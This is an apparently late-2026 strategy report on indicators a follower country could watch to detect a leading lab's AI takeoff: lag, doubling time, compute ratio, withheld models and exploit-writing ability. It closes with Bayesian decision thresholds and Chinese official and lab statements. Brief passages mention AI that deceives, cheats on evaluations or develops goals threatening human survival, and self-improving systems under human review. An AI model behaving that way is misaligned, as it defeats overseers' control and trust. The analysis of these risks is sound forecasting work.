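The lag alone would not reveal every way the bet can fail, so the table gives one reading for each. The thresholds are this report's own proposals, though some use published figures. A reading between "failing" and "holding" is unclear.

| What might go wrong | Quantity to watch | The bet is failing if | The bet is holding if | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
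| Copying takes longer each time | Lag of each new best follower model on its release day | It grows three times in a row | It shows no upward trend | 4 to 8 months, no clear trend |
| The same lag covers more progress | Lag divided by the leader's doubling time | It exceeds 3 | It stays below 2 | 1 to 2 |
| The leader's progress feeds on itself | The leader's doubling time | It is below 2.5 months and still falling | It is steady at 4 months or more | About 4 months |
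| The leader keeps its best models to itself | Time from first internal use to general release | It exceeds 6 months | It is 2 months or less | About 3.5 months in the best-documented case |
| The follower runs out of compute | Leader's compute divided by the follower's | It rises for a year | It falls by a quarter each year | 7 between countries, 16 between laboratories, probably rising |
| Some abilities resist copying | Time since the leader first showed a named ability | No follower matches it within 14 months | A follower matches it within 8 months | Full browser exploits still out of reach in July |

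The lag on release days varies from model to model, so one long lag is weak evidence of a trend. If the lag only fluctuated at random, three increases in a row would occur about 4% of the time, because four successive lags can come in 24 equally likely orders and only one of them rises every time. The follower has to use the same method throughout, since the choice of method can move the lag by six months, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At present, the only clear movement is a downward one in AISI's readings.

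Lag divided by doubling time is the number of doublings in the gap. At two doublings, the leader's model completes four-hour tasks when the follower's completes one-hour tasks, and at three it completes tasks that take a whole working day. A follower worried about the security of its networks should set its limit lower. With a lag of four to eight months and a doubling time of four months, the gap is one to two doublings. Adding the two months that ChinaTalk allows for unreleased models raises it to 1.5 to 2.5 doublings, which is already partly in the unclear range.

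The lag and the doubling time should describe the same skill. The lags above cover general ability or hacking, while METR's four-month doubling time covers software tasks. AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its separate hacking tasks, so it can track the length of task that models can complete. Its tests could supply both numbers for hacking.

A follower that can tolerate a fourfold gap reaches its limit when the leader's doubling time falls to 2.5 months, the threshold given earlier. For the gap to widen at a constant lag, the doubling time must be falling. Steady doubling leaves the gap unchanged, however steep the curve looks on an ordinary chart. Under Chan and colleagues' estimates, each doubling would take about three-quarters as long as the last, so a follower could check whether doubling times are shrinking at about that rate.

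The signs of acceleration so far depend on very few models. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic gained 18 points a year on Epoch's index, or 25 with scaling01's converted score for Mythos Preview, while OpenAI gained about 14. Anthropic's measure of how much research Claude leads could supplement these figures but not replace them. Participants in CSET's 2025 workshop could not agree on how likely a dramatic acceleration was, so a follower would do well to settle this threshold before the data arrive. Otherwise, each adviser could interpret the same numbers to support the view they already hold.

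The limit for holding back models is six months because, on IFP's estimate, a delay that long would cancel almost all the value of distillation. ChinaTalk's two months is a reasonable figure for the ordinary delay. Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case. Anthropic's staff had a version of it from 24 February 2026. Selected outsiders got it six weeks later, on 7 April, and the public got the roughly equal Fable 5 on about 9 June, 3.5 months after staff first had Mythos Preview. scaling01 cautions that the version staff used in February may not have been the one Anthropic later tested.

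A release can also be reversed. According to Hindustan Times, the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Fable 5 on 12 June, days after its launch, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone. A follower that relies on the leader's models should count such interruptions as withholding, whoever orders them.

For compute, the follower needs to know whether the ratio is falling fast enough. If it falls by a quarter each year, a sevenfold gap shrinks to fourfold in two years. That requires the follower's stock to grow a third faster than the leader's. A slower decline might still work in a takeoff that lasts a decade. If the ratio rises for a full year, waiting will not close the gap. The ratio was probably rising at the end of 2026, since the November rule on rented chips removes supply that Huawei can't yet replace.

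The last reading is a list of named abilities with dates. An average can hide a specific weakness that matters more than the average does. One ability worth listing is writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome, Google's web browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41, while K3 never did. On AISI's simulated network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 attack steps and the American models 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

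The testers had switched off the safeguards that customers face, so these results show the limit of what the American models can do. K3 had no safeguards that stopped it. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from the public version of a stronger American model, but a follower's government has to plan for what the American government can use. CAISI warns that its overall estimate of K3's hacking ability is unusually uncertain because it is based on only this one set of flaws.

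The fourteen-month limit is the longest lag in Epoch's series, and it fits a forecast made independently of that maximum. According to scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models should match Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, with a 90% range that runs until 18 June, a little over fourteen months after the model's April 2026 release. If no Chinese model has matched the score by then, the lag will be longer than any in Epoch's series and outside the forecast's range. The eight-month limit for a bet that is holding is CAISI's typical lag. For full browser exploits, fourteen months from the July 2026 test ends in September 2027, but the count should start earlier if American models could already produce such exploits before that test.

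Results on older abilities show that a slow start doesn't always end in failure. Eight months after o3's release, no Chinese model had passed it on Epoch's index, but the following April CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to GPT-5, which is stronger than o3. The follower missed the eight-month mark but stayed within the fourteen-month limit.

### Readings with more than one cause

A growing lag would be the most natural warning of a takeoff, but also the easiest to misread. If the lag rises from six months to nine in 2027, the leader may have entered a takeoff, the November chip rule may have delayed the follower's training runs, or Anthropic's defences may have deprived the follower of material to learn from. The first explanation calls for a crash programme, the second for a better supply of chips, and the third for more original research.

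The other readings help to tell these causes apart. In a takeoff, the leader's doubling time gets shorter even if nothing has changed for the follower. If chips are the problem, the leader's pace stays the same, the compute ratio rises and the follower's releases slip, as Zhipu's reportedly did. The lag should then grow most where training needs the most compute. If blocked distillation is the problem, companies that learn from American models should fall behind those that don't. ByteDance, whose founder barred distillation, would be a useful comparison if the ban holds in practice and ByteDance has about as many chips as its rivals.

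Several causes can also act together, as the chip rules and the defences did in the autumn of 2026. CFR suggested as early as the spring that the gap might be widening because American companies were using AI to build the next generation of models. If so, restrictions and faster research would both be lengthening the lag. A shorter doubling time would still be evidence of acceleration, but the follower could not attribute all of the extra lag to acceleration.

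Particular abilities raise the same problem. A follower cannot distil answers that the leader's models refuse to give, and American companies block requests for advanced hacking. That may be why Chinese models do so much worse at exploits than at ordinary programming, and The Decoder raises distillation as a possible explanation for K3's results. If so, the gap in exploits reflects how much a follower depends on the leader's models, and it would be a warning about what the follower could do alone even if the leader were not speeding up.

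The lag behind released models can shrink because the follower improves or because the leader stops releasing. scaling01 suspects that the second effect produced much of K3's apparent success, because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their most capable models amid uncertainty about the law. On that account, Chinese developers had caught up with one generation while the Americans were already working on the next. This is plausible but rests on guesses about unreleased models. A follower can guard against the error by adding the time that models were held back to the lag, as ChinaTalk's author does.

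As progress speeds up, a lag can also shrink while the capability gap stays the same because, as thezvi wrote about K3, "the months are denser now". AISI estimated the lag in hacking at six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven in 2026, so the midpoint fell from 8 months to 5.5. If the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4 over the same period, as Kokotajlo's revised estimate might suggest, the gap only shrank from 2.7-fold to 2.6-fold. This calculation is rough because it combines a lag in hacking with a doubling time for software tasks, and Kokotajlo may have corrected an old error instead of recording a change.

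## How long a follower needs to be sure

Most of these readings could have more than one cause, so a follower needs several before it can conclude that its bet has failed. Each takes months to arrive, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

### Why the evidence comes late

Suppose the leader's research starts to speed up in January. The first model to benefit might finish training in April, and the leader's staff might use it for two months before customers can. Outside testing would come next, and METR says one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because it involves about 1,000 runs, frequent restarts and manual checks for cheating. METR also skips some models. In mid-August 2026, the page where it publishes its results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and its latest addition dated from 8 May.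 The follower would therefore learn of the January change in June or July at best.

The scores are also noisy. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that modelling choices matter more as models outgrow the tasks. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% error in one model's score equals about 1.3 months of progress, but it can badly distort an estimate of the doubling time. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 1.7-fold in a quarter. If the newest score is 20% too low, the doubling time estimated from that quarter is seven months. If the score is 25% too high, the estimate is 2.8 months, close to the 2.5 months at which a follower should worry. Over a full year, the same errors give estimates of 4.5 and 3.6 months,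 so a follower can estimate the leader's pace more accurately by waiting longer.

METR has also run short of hard tasks. It warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, and it added the warning on the same day as its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that METR must add much longer ones. METR had not replaced Time Horizon 1.1 by mid-August, and a replacement might not continue the same series. One contributor to the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* thought that the measure might at some point not be worth maintaining in its original form, and that many of the alternatives would not be in human hours.

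A follower one or two doublings behind the leader stays within the range METR can measure for some months after the leader has left it. So the leader's pace, which should give the earliest warning, is the first to become unmeasurable.

A follower may not be able to see the leader's most important work. CSET's workshop report describes a possible future in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company. It ranks research tasks on a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs and expects little data on them until shortly before full automation. Outsiders already hear rumours about the leader's unreleased models. According to OhmyNews' *인류 지능 넘어선 AI, 우리는 '사육장의 소' 신세 될까* (2026), a Korean commentary, Axios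 reported on 24 November 2026 that people inside OpenAI and Anthropic considered some of them "too risky to release".

A follower's own researchers can't fill this gap, because they work with weaker systems. Qian says in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things than their Chinese counterparts do.

### A year of readings

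Suppose a follower thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader's advantage has become self-reinforcing. Every quarter it gets a result that is twice as likely if this is true as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each result doubles the odds. The odds start at 1 to 4, so after one quarter they are 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

| Readings so far | Odds | Probability | Leader's growth since the start, doubling every 4 months | Leader's growth since the start, doubling every 2 months |
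|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 4.8 times | 23 times |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 8 times | 64 times |

The follower needs a year to become 80% sure. In that year the frontier doubles three times at the current pace, and six times if the doubling time is two months.

This example is optimistic because every quarter brings a warning. Suppose instead that warnings come in 80% of quarters if the lead is self-reinforcing and in 40% if it isn't. A quarter without a warning is then three times as likely if the lead isn't self-reinforcing, so it cuts the odds of a self-reinforcing lead to a third of their previous value. Even if the lead is self-reinforcing, one quarter in five will pass without a warning, and the follower will need about two years to reach 80% confidence.

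The readings must also be independent. If the November chip rule lengthens the lag for four quarters in a row, the four readings are one piece of evidence. A follower that counted them separately would be 80% confident when the evidence justified only 33%.

Some people might never change their minds. CSET found that those who expect an explosion and those who expect a plateau can both explain away contrary evidence. If AI takes over more research tasks, a sceptic can say that these were the easy ones. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a believer can blame the software around it. Someone who thinks every result is equally likely whether or not an explosion is coming multiplies their odds by one each quarter, so the odds never change.

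### When to change course

A follower does not have to be sure before it acts. Let p be the probability that the lead is self-reinforcing, C the cost of changing course needlessly, and M the loss from changing too late. Changing course now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, while carrying on has an expected cost of p × M. Changing is better when

p > C / (C + M).

If M is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. The follower in the example was already at 20%, so it should have changed course before taking its first reading.

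M is easy to overestimate, because it includes only the loss that an earlier change would have prevented. If a response worked only 12% of the time, as strong measures did in Sytsma's self-reinforcing runs, a follower that stood to lose 75 times C would have an M of nine times C. M also shrinks as takeoff proceeds. Once nothing the follower does can help, M is zero, and under the rule the follower should not pay for a change.

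The rule also assumes that the follower must decide now or never, but it could wait for another reading. If that reading would settle the question completely, M in the formula is replaced by m, the loss from waiting if the lead is self-reinforcing. If a loss of nine times C builds up evenly over four quarters and the next reading is one quarter away, m is 2.25 times C and the threshold rises to 31%, so a follower at 20% should wait. Real readings are much less conclusive, so the right threshold is between 10% and 31%. It is closer to 10% if the first few months matter most, which is likely for anything that takes years to build.

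The table shows how many warnings in a row, each doubling the odds, would bring different followers to the simple threshold.

| Loss from changing too late (M) | Threshold | Starting at 2% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × C | 10% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 × C | 25% | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 50% | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| C / 4 | 80% | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

With a prior of 20%, the follower should act today if M is nine times C and wait a year if M is a quarter of C. The smaller M is reasonable for someone who thinks takeoff will last a decade or that the leader would not use its advantage. A follower that starts at 2% would wait nine months even in the top row. The prior and M are both judgements, and people who agree on all the data can differ on them by a factor of ten.

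### The case against acting early

A crash programme is expensive, and the money would not be available for the factories that a slower takeoff would reward.

Confident predictions about AI have also failed. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A government that had reorganised its economy around either forecast would have wasted a great deal.

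Some experts still reject the idea that AI will start to generate better and better AIs by itself. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley of University College London calls it "nonsense" and argues that AI would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. In one experiment, a system called A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds trying out ways to train a language model and improved the model's scores only modestly. These are good reasons for a low prior, but they don't justify ignoring new readings, because an early failure reveals little about much stronger systems.

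Leaders also have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when Amodei published his call to slow down. On 14 September 2026 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed such calls as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook, Mint reports. *AI“养虎为患”论的“虎”是谁？* (黄, 2026) reports that some Chinese commentators frame the debate as a "new AI cold war". A follower is right to discount a warning that the leader would issue whether or not it were true, because such a warning is not evidence either way. If a company withholds a model for six months and loses the sales, that is better evidence than any essay, because it is expensive to fake.

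Finally, a follower that reacts may speed up the race. Qian argues that American anxiety about losing to China leads people to overreact to selective evidence. She is writing about Washington, but officials in Beijing could likewise overreact to a lag that had grown for reasons other than a fast takeoff. The United States would probably respond to a Chinese crash programme by moving faster or tightening its chip controls, and either would widen the gap that the programme was meant to close.

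This objection changes the calculation more than the others do. If the follower loses K from the leader's response whether or not the alarm was justified, the threshold becomes (C + K) / (C + M). When M is nine times C and K is twice C, the threshold rises from 10% to 30%, so the follower, who is only 20% sure, should hold back.

However, K depends on what the follower does. Training engineers, drawing up plans to pool chips and paying for original research would alarm hardly anyone, and they cost little if takeoff never comes. They pass the test at a probability of a few per cent, while taking over every data centre in the country might need 30% or more. The case against acting early is therefore much stronger for drastic steps than for cheap ones.

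### What Chinese officials and laboratories have said

Chinese officials discuss sudden jumps in AI mostly as a danger to human control. The Cyberspace Administration of China warned of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" in the 2025 edition of its safety framework. Mint's account of the new edition, published on 14 September 2026, mentions AI that acts on people's behalf, interacts with the physical world and deceives. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping said AI should always remain under human control, according to NDTV's *Explained*. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, ran a commentary on keeping technology a human tool (Wen 2026, *让技术永远成为人的工具*), which Sinocism translated.

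*Qiushi* went further on 16 November, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

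In September, Beijing's message on its rivalry with the United States was to catch up. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote on 13 September that AI was the main battleground of that rivalry. He also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. According to Mint, Beijing had reacted to Mythos with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, and Zhipu claimed in August that it had done so. Beijing was therefore responding to a specific hacking ability. Such a sign is hard to misread, but it comes late, because the leader has to reveal the model first.

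Laboratories talk more directly about automating research. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*, in The Standard, reported that a July memo from Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, made "fully self training" one of the company's four research priorities. On 13 September, Zhipu said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising, or roughly $3 billion, on its next models and on a system that trains itself.

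Four days later, Tang announced an early result. AI agents had done most of the work of moving one of Zhipu's models onto Chinese-made chips, and the system's throughput had risen 3.2-fold in two weeks, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*. Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that the smallest loop already existed. In iFeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), he says that people still set the goals and review every risky change. The result measures how fast a model runs, not how fast research proceeds, and large gains come easily when the software is immature, as Tang says it is for these chips. By 2 November he was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning about human oversight, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*.

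The closest thing to a public list of signs came in mid-September from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* summarises their scale. At the first stage, AI carries out improvements that engineers have designed, and at the last it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. Improvements count only if successor systems inherit them. The scale could show how independent a system has become, but it does not measure speed, and the researchers gave no timetable.

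None of these statements includes a lag, a doubling time or a date that would make China change its strategy, though officials may have private thresholds. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, and Qian found in the spring that Chinese scientists did not expect self-improvement to take the form of a rapid software explosion. If so, many of those who would have to raise the alarm start out thinking a fast takeoff is unlikely, and would need a long run of warnings to change their minds.

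### Setting the test in advance

A follower that doubts takeoff can shorten this process by writing down, before the data arrive, what would change its mind. Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from early 2025, does something similar. It describes a slow and a fast path to AGI and lists the signs that would tell them apart.

Some of Newman's signs have proved usable. On his slow path, AI has particular trouble with problems that take people more than a few hours. By May 2026 METR had run out of tasks long enough to measure the best models, which is evidence for the fast path. But METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to score. Newman also wanted to see progress on work without clear right and wrong answers, where METR finds that AI does worse. Other signs were too vague to settle anything, such as whether OpenAI's o3 would consistently wow people.

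A usable statement includes a measure, a tester the leader does not control, a number and a deadline. It also specifies what the follower will do if the measure reaches that number, and which measure will replace the original if it stops working, as METR's did above 16 hours. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao Shunyu said that once somebody has proved a method, Chinese researchers can basically work it out "within a few months". A government that relies on this claim could turn it into such a statement by naming the next important method when it appears and agreeing that a failure to reproduce it within a year would count against the strategy.

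The best sign is one that the sceptic considers very unlikely unless the lead is self-reinforcing. Suppose the test is whether the leader's doubling time, measured over a full year, falls below 2.5 months by the end of 2027. The sceptic gives this a 50% chance if the lead is self-reinforcing and a 5% chance if it is not. That result would multiply the odds of a self-reinforcing lead by ten and raise a probability of 20% to 71%, almost as much as four ordinary readings would. Someone who started at 2% would go to 17%, above the 10% threshold. If the deadline passes without such a result, 20% falls to 12%, so the sceptic also has something to gain from agreeing to the test.

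If a government publishes the threshold, the leader could delay releases to stay just short of it. The government could instead deposit the statement with a body that must report when the threshold is reached. This would hide the test from the leader and make it hard for officials to change the threshold after seeing the result.
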